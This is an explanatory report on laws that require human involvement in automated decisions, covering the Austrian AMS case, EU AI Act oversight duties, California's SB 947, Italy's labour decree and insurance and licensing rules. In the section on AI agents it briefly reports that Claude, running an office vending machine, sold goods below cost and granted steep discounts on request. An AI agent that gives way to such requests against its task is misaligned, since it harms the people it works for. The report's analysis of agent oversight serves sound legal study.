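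### Scoring Austrian jobseekers

In 2016, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a program to estimate each jobseeker's chances of finding work. It used ten kinds of data, such as age group, sex, education, health impairments, care duties and the regional labour market. It sorted people into groups with high, medium or low chances. The AMS planned to concentrate its support on the middle group, so a person's classification could influence whether she received an expensive training course. An adviser would discuss the result with her and make the final decision. If she disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record her disagreement.

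The data protection authority investigated on its own initiative. In August 2020 it prohibited the system from January 2021, when advisers across the country were due to start using it, unless the AMS could find a suitable legal basis by then. Advisers were supposed to make the final decision, but the authority did not trust this safeguard because it relied on internal instructions that nobody outside the AMS could check and that, in the authority's view, did not bind the AMS. Consultations were also getting shorter, so the authority argued that it could not rule out advisers routinely adopting the computed result.

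The Federal Administrative Court rejected this reasoning in December 2020. It considered the instructions binding and pointed to the training that advisers received. It treated whether any advisers later ignored the instructions as a separate question from whether the system was lawful.

In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) overturned that judgment. It noted that the score in SCHUFA counted as a decision even though the lender also had the final say. The court reasoned that the training and instructions might show that advisers would not rely on the program alone, but that its result could still largely determine which group a person ended up in. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established what else advisers would consider and how much weight they would give it.

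This extends SCHUFA, which involved an agency and a separate lender, to a case where the AMS both ran the program and employed the advisers. If a court can separate a score from the decision of an employee in the same organization, a bank that scores its own applicants can't rely only on the loan officer's formal authority. It has to show how much the score influences her.

The lower court considered that question and again ruled for the AMS. On 1 September 2025 it held that advisers had full power to decide and could use additional information to override the program, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The court did not permit an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

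There was a reasonable case for this result. The program had no data on motivation, addiction, debts or housing, and an adviser could learn about these by talking to the jobseeker. But the prohibition came before the national launch, so the courts had to rely on the instructions, training and design of the system. They did not have a large body of ordinary decisions that would show how often advisers overrode the program. Nobody knows whether advisers with short appointments and other people waiting would have asked about things like debts.

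The victory also came too late for the AMS to resume using the program, although Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting its continued use. In VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, AMS head Johannes Kopf says the agency had to delete everything connected with the program in autumn 2020 and lost work worth around €2.5 million. He has no plans to revive it and thinks one would probably use AI today instead of the old regression calculations. The regulator's order thus kept the program out of jobcentres for good, even though a court eventually annulled the order.

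Both the AMS and Uber argued that trained employees had the final say. Uber lost because it could not show what its employees had contributed to dismissals that had already happened, while the AMS won with a plan for what its advisers would do. When courts look at authority and procedure, an organisation with no track record will probably pass the test more easily, because evidence of inattention accumulates only once people start using a system.

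### The British inquiry into hiring

A regulator can also ask organisations how they use automation before anyone complains. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) did this with a selection of employers that use automated recruitment tools. According to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), the ICO found that automation brought significant benefits, especially early in hiring, but that the employers needed to be more open with candidates, involve people more consistently and monitor better for bias.

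"More consistently" suggests that some candidates got a real human assessment and others didn't, though the summary gives no figures. Court cases rarely reveal this variation, because a judge who hears about one rejected candidate learns how the employer treated that candidate and perhaps what its policy says. The judge might not learn, for example, that the employer has careful recruiters for senior posts but lets software reject applicants for warehouse jobs.

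The ICO responded with draft guidance and consulted on it until 29 May 2026. It wants employers to assess how much people really contribute to decisions and to be cautious about letting tools make final decisions instead of just analysing candidates' data. It also expects employers to check for bias monthly and give clear information about the right to human review. British law now permits fully automated decisions in more cases than it did before 2025, so the ICO is partly asking employers to keep people involved where the law no longer requires it. The guidance is only advice, and an employer that ignores it may never face a penalty unless the ICO follows up.

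### What the organisations had to change

The outcomes fall into four groups. The table sorts each case by its main result, although some orders had several parts.

| Result | Cases | What the organisation had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human review ordered | Foodinho and Deliveroo, Italy, 2021 | Let riders obtain human intervention and contest decisions |
| Information ordered, or a fine for not providing it | Uber and Ola, Amsterdam, 2023; banks in Berlin and Hamburg | Explain the decision properly |
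| Decision undone | Uber drivers, Amsterdam, April 2021 | Reinstate the drivers |
| System stopped or restricted | AMS, 2020, annulled in 2025; KSV1870, 2025 | Stop or limit the automated processing |

Only the Italian orders directly required a company to give people access to a reviewer, and only for riders who asked. Orders to provide information can lead to more human involvement later, because someone who understands a refusal can better challenge it and demand a review. But the same person has to make that second effort, possibly after years of litigation.

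Stopping a system probably keeps more people involved than any of the other remedies. Without the program, Austrian advisers had to keep assessing jobseekers themselves. The AMS had wanted to allocate support more efficiently, so the prohibition preserved human work that the program might have reduced. The order had the strongest effect on staffing in any of these cases, but an Austrian court later found it unlawful.

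The German cases in particular give employers fairly little reason to keep their human reviewers. A bank that automates all its refusals and has a good argument that an exception applies would learn from the Hamburg fine to invest in clear explanations and answer requests promptly. It would need some people to handle the reviews that customers ask for, but nothing in the fine would lead it to have an employee check every refusal before it is issued.

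### Decisions that nobody contests

These cases don't show how often organisations break Article 22. Even the published fines are difficult to count. GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of 3,059 fines, lists the articles behind the Hamburg penalty as "unknown" and files the case under general data processing principles. A search for Article 22 would therefore miss one of the best-known recent fines for automated decisions. Orders without fines, such as the one against the AMS, are even easier to overlook.

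The larger problem is that the people who complain are unrepresentative of those affected. The Hamburg customers had good credit, so a refusal must have surprised them. An applicant with a patchy payment history would be more likely to accept a refusal, even if the program had also made a mistake in her case. Worker Info Exchange helped Uber's drivers bring their case, and noyb helped the energy customer. Someone who applies for forty jobs and hears nothing from thirty has little reason to ask any one employer whether a person read her application.

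Organisations that disguise automation well are also less likely to end up in court. Few customers will suspect automation if every refusal carries an employee's name, whereas a bank that openly describes its decisions as automated gives them a reason to ask questions. A small number of cases could therefore result from widespread compliance, or from reviewers approving nearly every automated decision without customers finding out.

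Better access to the files would not fully solve this. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), point out that it is hard to prove that a reviewer relied too much on a machine, partly because the correct decision is often unknown. Suppose Uber's software flags 100 drivers for fraud and the risk team deactivates 95 of them. The team may have done its job well if 95 had committed fraud, but if only 60 had, at least 35 innocent people lost their income. The override rate is 5% in both cases, so a court would have to find out what the drivers had done to tell them apart.

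## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act starts with the company that builds the system, while Article 22 of the GDPR usually comes into play after a decision has gone against someone. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Their oversight duties cover only high-risk systems, meaning safety components of certain regulated products and systems for the uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include CV sorting and credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, so the Act requires no human oversight for most AI systems.

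Suppose a retailer uses a vendor's software to score applicants for 40 warehouse jobs. Of the 2,000 people who apply, the software automatically rejects the 1,500 with the lowest scores, and one recruiter oversees it.

### From the vendor to the recruiter

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the software so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The vendor can build safeguards into the product, specify measures for the retailer to carry out, or do both. For example, it might add a screen that lists rejected applicants, or write in the instructions that someone should check fifty rejections a week. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

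Article 26 requires the retailer to follow the vendor's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It otherwise lets the retailer organise its own staff, and sets no minimum number of recruiters or time per file. The vendor could set such requirements in its instructions, and an instruction to read every rejection would bind the retailer. But the vendor has a reason to ask for little, because software that needs five recruiters is harder to sell than software that needs one.

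A company can have both sets of duties. The legal blog Data Protection Report, in *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), lists creating an agent to sift CVs among the ways an organisation that uses AI can become a provider. If the retailer builds its own screening agent on a general-purpose model, it may have to solve the design problem as well as find the recruiter.

### What the recruiter must be able to do

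Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the design must give the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under point (a), the recruiter must be able to understand what the software can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. She should know, for example, that the vendor tested it mainly on office jobs, or that it often misreads foreign certificates. She also needs to see the results together, such as in a weekly summary, because each rejection might look reasonable by itself even if the software has rejected nearly everyone with a gap in their employment history.

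Under point (b), the recruiter must be able to "remain aware" that she may rely too much on the score, a tendency called automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise the Act for requiring only the provider to enable this awareness, although the over-reliance happens at the deployer and has organisational as well as technical causes. A vendor that puts a warning beside every score could argue that it has met its duty, even if the retailer gives the recruiter 300 files a day. The retailer might then be failing to give her the "necessary support", but Article 26 doesn't define support. The recruiter may also be aware of the bias and still rely too much on the score.

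Under point (c), the recruiter must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could be an applicant's estimated chance of staying for a year, her rank among this week's applicants, or a measure of how closely her CV resembles those of current staff. A recruiter who mistakes a ranking for a probability will turn down good applicants in weeks when the competition is strong.

Point (d) is the overseer's power to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", or not to use the system at all. The wording doesn't require her to do this before the output takes effect. If the software emails its rejections immediately, she can reverse one the next morning, but by then the applicant may have accepted another job. Software can also give her the power the Act requires while discouraging her from using it, for example by letting her accept a score with one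 click but making her write a paragraph to override it.

Finally, point (e) requires that she be able to intervene or bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", with a stop button or something similar. A safe state for a factory robot usually means that it stops moving, while for hiring software it presumably means that no more rejections go out and the applications wait for a person to read them. If the retailer has dismissed its other recruiters, stopping the software in the weeks before Christmas would leave her with 2,000 files to read alone, and she might well hesitate to do it. Article 26 obliges deployers to suspend a system when they have reason to think that it may present certain risks even when used as instructed. But neither article obliges them to keep enough trained staff to do the work without the system, so an organisation can keep its formal power to stop a system long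 after it has lost the practical ability to manage without it.

Deployers also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so far as they control them. If the logs record which files the recruiter opened and which scores she changed, an authority could use them to check whether she really reviews anything. But six months is short. In the Austrian mail-order case, the customer asked about his credit score two years after the company looked it up.

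### The power to intervene

Article 14 requires what Baum and Laux call a switch, meaning that a person must be able to intervene, whereas Article 22 can require what they call a gate. The two laws compare as follows for the retailer.

| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | A solely automated decision with significant effects | A high-risk use, whether or not a person decides |
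| Who has to act? | The organisation that takes the decision | The provider and the deployer |
| What does the human do? | Takes part before the rejection or, if an exception applies, reviews it on request | Monitors the system and can override or stop it |
| How many of the 1,500 rejections must someone read? | All of them or, if an exception applies, those that applicants contest | No fixed number |
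| What if a recruiter properly reassesses every file? | The article no longer applies | The duties remain |

The retailer has to comply with both the AI Act and the GDPR, since Article 26 of the AI Act leaves its obligations under other laws intact. If no exception to Article 22 of the GDPR covers the automatic rejections, they are unlawful even if a recruiter can stop the system.

The last row shows where the AI Act adds most. Even an employer that has people reassess every application must train them, give them authority and keep the logs. The vendor must also help them resist the software's suggestions. The Act therefore covers the ordinary situation in which a person signs off on a decision that software has recommended.

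The Act also deals with one of the obstacles that kept cases out of court, which was that people didn't know whether software had been used. Article 26 requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people that they are subject to such a system, even when it only assists with a decision. A rejected job applicant would then know whether software had scored her, though she still wouldn't know whether the recruiter had opened her file.

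### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14 requires people to act before a decision takes effect in only one case, remote biometric identification. Such a system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. Suppose a camera at a stadium matches a visitor to a list of banned fans. Under Article 14(5), the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. (Whether the stadium may use the camera at all is a question for other laws, such as the GDPR.)

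A second person helps most if the two make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. The benefit shrinks if the second person can see the first one's answer, or if the same blurred image misleads both. The word "separately" suggests that the legislators wanted independent checks, but Article 14 doesn't say whether the second person may know what the first decided. The rule also ties staffing to the number of matches, which nothing else in the article does. At five minutes per check, checking 200 matches a day twice each would take more than 33 hours of work.

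The two-person requirement has two important limits. First, it applies only to identification, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish from verification, or confirming that someone is who she claims to be. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photo therefore doesn't need two people to confirm a match, unless it also searches a criminal database. Second, EU or national law can drop the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. A false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception removes much of the rule's value. When police search for someone in recorded material, Article 26 still bars them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's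 output, but this rule is weaker because one officer might be enough to satisfy it.

### Why a nominal human does not change the class

The vendor of the hiring software might try to avoid all these duties by stating in its manual that a recruiter always makes the final decision. The Commission rejects this argument in its draft guidelines because a system's class depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. The Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so a provider can't also use it as a reason to call the system low-risk.

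There is a way out of the high-risk class, but it depends on how little the machine does. Under Article 6(3), a system for one of the listed uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must meet at least one of four conditions, which in hiring might look like this:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the job applied for.
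- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by tidying the language of a recruiter's report without changing its conclusion.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as an unusual shortlist that a person should look at again.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing CVs so that recruiters can search them.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does more than a procedural task, and software that recommends what to do in a particular case goes beyond a preparatory task. If a tool flags a past decision, the person who reconsiders it must carry out a meaningful and comprehensive review, looking at what the original decision-maker considered as well as the tool's result. This requirement is close to the Working Party's test for meaningful involvement under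 Article 22. Splitting software into small modules that each look harmless doesn't help it meet the conditions, because the Commission assesses the combination as one system.

A system that serves a listed use and profiles people is always high-risk, so it cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's performance at work, which very likely covers software that scores job applicants. The rule can also cover tools that check human decision-makers. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from a firm's earlier hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The system remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. A similar tool could qualify for the exemption if it only compared officials' past decisions on benefits and did not assess the officials.

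The two laws therefore give firms different incentives. A firm can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the actual decision, but to avoid the high-risk class it has to give the software less to do. If the hiring software only filed the CVs, recruiters would have to evaluate 2,000 applicants themselves, which would keep far more human judgement in the process than Article 14 does. But the retailer bought the software to avoid that work, so few vendors of scoring tools are likely to limit their products this way.

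The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can ask for the documents, reclassify the system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

The guidelines are late and, as of early December, still appear to be a draft. Article 6 required the Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, and the Commission published the draft on 19 May. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. According to the newsletter, the draft is not binding but is likely to influence how national authorities read Article 6. The passages on humans who are only nominally involved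 closely follow the wording of the Act, so they will probably stay in the final version.

### Duties that do not apply yet

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028.

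Authorities can't enforce Articles 14 and 26 before December 2027, so none can yet have fined a provider for a system that people can't oversee, or a deployer for an untrained reviewer. For now, anyone predicting how strictly they will interpret terms like "effectively" and "necessary support" has to rely on the text, the guidance and experience with other laws.

Technical standards are meant to make these words more concrete. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's timeline, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The EU gave the delay as one reason for postponing the rules. By October 2026 the bodies had published only one harmonised standard for these systems,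 on quality management.

The standard on human oversight has at least reached public comment. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft contains requirements as well as guidance, but it mainly addresses organisations that put AI systems on the market and is not specific to any sector. A document that has to cover both hiring software and medical devices is unlikely to specify how many files a recruiter can properly review in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. This would help with design, but deployers would still decide the workload.

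### Oversight of AI agents

Article 14 suits software that produces a score for a person to act on. It is harder to apply to AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act rests on the unstated assumption that AI systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that the companies involved have clearly divided roles. They find the Act's oversight duties ill-suited to systems meant to run largely on their own.

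In one experiment, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Over a month, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked, and the business lost money. A supervisor who saw one of the discounts might have thought it harmless. Article 14's power to override "the output" is not much use when the damage comes from a pattern of outputs. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. A firm could not satisfy Article 14 with AI oversight alone, because the article requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system.

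Suppose the retailer replaces its scoring software with an agent that finds candidates, writes to them, answers their questions, arranges interviews and drops people who reply too late. If the agent takes 20 steps for each of 2,000 candidates, it takes 40,000 steps. A recruiter who spent ten seconds on each step would need about 111 hours, or nearly three working weeks, and ten seconds is too short for a proper review. If she reads a weekly summary instead, she may discover that the agent has been dropping people who work night shifts and answer late, but only after they have lost their chance at the job.

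Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that reacting to an agent's actions is not enough, because checking each step removes the autonomy for which people use an agent, and checking the overall pattern is too coarse. They propose that a person also oversee the agent in advance, by setting the rules, limits and values it must respect and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. After the agent has worked within these limits, she inspects its logs and justifications and revises the limits for the next round. In their example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group and refers to her only those that need her attention.

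Baum and colleagues consider overseeing an agent through rules written beforehand to be arguably in line with Article 14. The article requires measures that fit a system's level of autonomy, which leaves room for different kinds of oversight. It also requires that people can oversee AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", and rules written beforehand might seem to fall outside that period. Baum and colleagues answer that each use of an agent has its own phases of specification, action and inspection. On this view, a recruiter who sets the limits for a new round of hiring is already overseeing the system in use.

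This reply works reasonably well for understanding and monitoring an agent, and a stop button still works. It is weaker on the power to override the output in a particular situation, because an agent instructed to refer doubtful cases will refer only those that someone foresaw or that it classifies as doubtful. If nobody thought about night-shift workers, the recruiter has the legal power to keep them in the process but never learns that she should use it. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that specification can fail and discuss the risk of an illusion of control. A court might accept advance limits as one of the measures Article 14 requires and still ask whether the recruiter could have noticed a harmful pattern in time.

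The duties apply to an agent only if it is high-risk, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that many agents are not. The Commission's draft treats agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as a single system, so an employer could not avoid the duties by dividing hiring among several agents. But if authorities accept oversight exercised in advance, one person who writes the limits and reads the logs could oversee agents that do the work of a whole recruitment department.

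## Laws that reserve a decision or a job for a person

Under the EU AI Act, one person may oversee thousands of decisions. Other laws require a person to make a particular decision, or allow only a person to do certain work. In the autumn of 2026, California and Italy adopted laws of this kind a week apart, both covering dismissals. Older examples cover health insurance, the professions and the railways.

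Suppose the retailer also uses software to track its warehouse pickers, who collect items for customers' orders. One picker's scanner records 60 items an hour against a target of 100, and the software recommends dismissing her. How much a manager has to do before the picker loses her job depends on the law where the warehouse is.

### Dismissals in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers computational tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. According to an employer-side analysis in the National Law Review, this will probably include ordinary products such as attendance trackers and customer-rating systems if they feed into personnel decisions.

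An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The act requires no review if the output played a smaller part in the decision.

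The act doesn't define "primarily", so the retailer could defend itself by saying that the manager looked at the recommendation but dismissed the picker mainly for other reasons. The burden of proof makes this defence harder to use. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must demonstrate either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the act. The Amsterdam appeal court reached a similar position in the Uber case, but had to infer it from general data protection law.

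The duty to corroborate is weaker than it sounds because the reviewer may rely on the same data that produced the output. She may use other evidence, such as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files or interviews with witnesses, but she doesn't have to. A manager who opens the scanner log will see the same 60 items an hour that the software recorded. She won't learn that the picker spent the month on garden furniture while her colleagues handled phone cases, and the act doesn't require her to ask. Khan found a duty to compile independent evidence in a Californian bill, but the enacted text lacks it. A reviewer whose task is to corroborate a decision also starts from the software's answer, which seems likely to encourage automation bias.

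The picker gets a written notice with her dismissal. It must tell her that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a human reviewed and corroborated the output, and whom she can contact. She can then ask for a meaningful description of the data about her that the system used. So she doesn't have to guess whether software was involved. (An employer that denies relying primarily on the system doesn't have to send the notice, however.)

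### What California left out

The act covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring, promotion, pay or shifts, and it protects only employees. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that earlier drafts covered "workers" and the deactivation of accounts, which is how apps usually dismiss drivers. Later amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed deactivation from the main duties, though it remains in the clause on the burden of proof, apparently by oversight. The earlier drafts would also have given workers a copy of twelve months of their data, while the final act gives employees only a description.

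A union can waive the act in a collective agreement if the agreement does so explicitly, sets the terms of employment and protects workers from algorithmic management. Such an agreement could set better rules than the statute, because a union that knows the warehouse can bargain over how the employer sets targets. The act also exempts systems that employers need to comply with federal requirements on defence, space and aircraft development.

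SB 947 is a smaller successor to SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in 2025. SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers before using automated systems for many employment decisions (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, Newsom objected to its "unfocused notification" requirements, and the new bill responded to his concerns. SB 947 requires notice only after a decision against the employee. A dismissed worker can then contest what the system did to her, but workers lose the advance notice that would have let them object to its design or targets.

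The California Privacy Protection Agency had meanwhile written regulations on automated decisionmaking technology that fill some of the gaps in SB 947, which leaves them in force for the businesses they bind. The regulations apply to decisions on hiring, pay and dismissal, including for independent contractors, and to decisions on lending, housing, education and healthcare. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027.

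These regulations apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To be exempt, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is close to the European test for meaningful involvement, but here it is part of a binding rule. A business without such a person must notify people, explain the decision if they ask, and in principle let them opt out of the technology. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. As with GDPR Article 22, a business that automates its decisions may then need people only for the appeals.

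### Void dismissals in Italy

Italy's Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 took effect on 23 October. According to the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Article 41 reserves final decisions on starting, changing or ending employment to a natural person with "effective and autonomous" power to decide. The rule covers performance assessments and disciplinary measures. An employee cannot waive the protection by consenting, and a decision that breaches the rule is void.

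If the warehouse were in Italy, the manager would therefore have to make the decision herself. The National Law Review advises employers to check that she can understand the information behind the recommendation, consider the picker's circumstances and decide differently. Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026) quotes the lawyer Ettore Di Stefano, who thinks a human signature will not be enough and the company must show a real process behind it. No court has had time to test this reading, but it fits the word "autonomous" well, since a manager whose boss criticises her whenever she disagrees with the software has little autonomy, even if she is formally allowed to overrule it.

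The decree adds less to existing law than its publicity suggests. Dagnino points out in *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro* that Article 22 of the GDPR already prohibited most of these decisions. Consent rarely works as an exception in employment, because an employee cannot freely refuse. Article 41 mainly removes the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, so an Italian employer can no longer argue that it has too many employees to consider each dismissal individually.

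It leaves that argument available for recruitment, where employers are most likely to use it. Searching for and selecting candidates does not count as a final decision, even when it excludes someone from the next stage. In the retailer's earlier recruitment round, software rejected 1,500 of 2,000 applicants, and Article 41 wouldn't affect any of those rejections. Dagnino calls the choice pragmatic, because early users of AI in recruitment often involve no human at that point, but he finds it hard to justify in principle. A rejection has the same effect on a candidate whether it comes early or late. He asks whether an employer could let software reduce the field to two people and then choose between them on its recommendation. (The GDPR still applies to the earlier rejections, and the AI Act will from December 2027.)

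The late amendment that excluded selection may also have weakened the rest of the article. It introduced the term "final decision" alongside "definitive decision", and Dagnino worries that employers will use the difference to avoid the ban in other employment decisions. The retailer might, for example, call an automated performance rating a preliminary step and the dismissal that follows from it the final decision. Dagnino also notes that the government adopted the employment rules without a specific mandate from parliament. The Italian constitution requires such decrees to stay within the powers that parliament delegates, so an employer ordered to reinstate a worker might challenge the article as unconstitutional.

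Article 41 also gives employees the right to have a person explain the decision intelligibly, including how far AI contributed and which parameters mattered most. The picker could learn that her hourly rate decided the case and reply that nobody had adjusted it for heavy goods. A companion decree, in force since 30 September, applies beyond employment. It creates a criminal offence connected with high-risk AI and the omission of human oversight measures, according to Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And Work* (2026). A manager may take the risk of prosecution more seriously than a fine on her company.

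### Platform workers in the EU

The EU Platform Work Directive of 2024 has the clearest wording of the employment laws. A person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule covers self-employed riders and drivers as well as employees, so it protects a group that California dropped from SB 947.

The directive also requires platforms to provide enough staff to oversee their automated systems. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. A reviewer who fears for her job will probably overturn few decisions, but neither SB 947 nor the AI Act includes this protection. A worker who loses her account must receive written reasons. She can request a review, and the platform must reply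 within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that in late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had written it into law, and that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Lithuania also met the deadline, according to an EUobserver survey cited in 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and a few had adopted parts of the directive.

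The delay matters because an EU directive binds governments, so a rider in Berlin generally can't rely on it against a private platform until Germany passes a law to implement it. Until then, the rider has to use the GDPR. The European Commission can now start infringement proceedings, which may end in fines. Human Rights Watch cites a precedent from 2025, when the EU Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for implementing the whistle-blower directive late.

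Late laws may also turn out weaker than existing ones. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) quotes Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute, who sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protections in other parts of labour law. She is not very alarmed by the delay itself, since several countries have had or will soon have elections.

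### Refusing to pay for treatment

For many treatments, health insurers decide in advance whether to pay. An insurer may decide against a patient because her policy doesn't cover the treatment or because it judges that she doesn't medically need it. Laws that require human involvement mostly concern decisions about medical need.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. SB 1120 is more specific than SB 947 because it names both the qualification and the evidence required. California already barred any "individual" without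 such competence from refusing care on medical grounds. The new law closed a gap in that rule, since an insurer might have argued that software was not an individual.

Software may still approve treatment by itself. This makes sense for patients, because an automatic approval gives them what their doctor asked for. But it means that the number of clinicians an insurer needs depends on how many requests the software does not approve.

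Texas's SB 815, which took effect in September 2025, goes further by barring an insurer's reviewing agent from using an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", though the agent may use AI for administrative support and fraud detection. In California a doctor can read the software's recommendation to refuse before she decides, but in Texas that recommendation would arguably be part of the determination. It is less clear whether the Texas law allows software to approve 85 requests out of 100 and send the other 15 to a doctor without comment. The software has made no recommendation on those 15, but the doctor knows it did not approve them. The state's insurance commissioner can audit how reviewing agents use these systems, and so could find out how such an arrangement works. Washington's legislators have also moved to reserve medical refusals for licensed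 clinicians.

All of these laws allow a clinician to agree with the software every time. The text of a statute can't establish whether insurers' doctors actually examine the files.

### Professions and train crews

Licensing laws usually protect a whole occupation, and some countries are now adapting them to AI. Italy's Law 132 (*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) has applied since October 2025. Article 13 allows members of the "intellectual professions", such as law, accountancy and architecture, to use AI only for instrumental and supporting tasks. Their own intellectual work must prevail, and they must tell clients in plain language which AI systems they use.

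It is hard to measure whether human work "prevails". An accountant who once spent five hours on a set of accounts may now spend 20 minutes checking what an AI system has prepared. Time is a difficult measure to use because the software's part is hard to express in hours. Judgement is another possible measure, and those 20 minutes might include every difficult decision in the file. The article sets no penalty of its own, so the question will most likely come before a court when a client refuses to pay or a professional body disciplines a member. Professional bodies must include AI in their training rules by 23 April 2027, according to a union statement in Il Giornale del Lazio's *Roma* (2026).

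Law 132 is stricter about judges. When a court uses AI, the judge alone decides how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess the facts and evidence, and what to order. Law 132 also leaves medical decisions to doctors.

American restrictions on AI therapy reserve the activity itself for people. In August 2025 Illinois banned anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use software for administration and for drafting treatment plans, if she reviews and approves the plans. But the software may not make therapeutic decisions independently or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Because a person has to conduct the conversation, the law ties the number of therapists to the hours of therapy that people receive.

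Railway rules require a person but don't specify any decision for that person to make. In April 2024, the US Federal Railroad Administration adopted a rule requiring most trains to have at least two crew members. To run a train with only one, a railway must qualify for an exception or apply for approval with a risk assessment.

Such protection can be insecure, because changes of government were enough to reverse the agency's position on this rule twice in eight years without any vote in Congress. The agency proposed a crew requirement in 2016, then withdrew the proposal in 2019 and tried to stop states from setting their own. A federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. Railways challenged the 2024 rule in court.

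### A job or a signature

The laws differ most in how much human work they require for each additional decision.

| Law | Decision or work covered | What the person must do | Remedy | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
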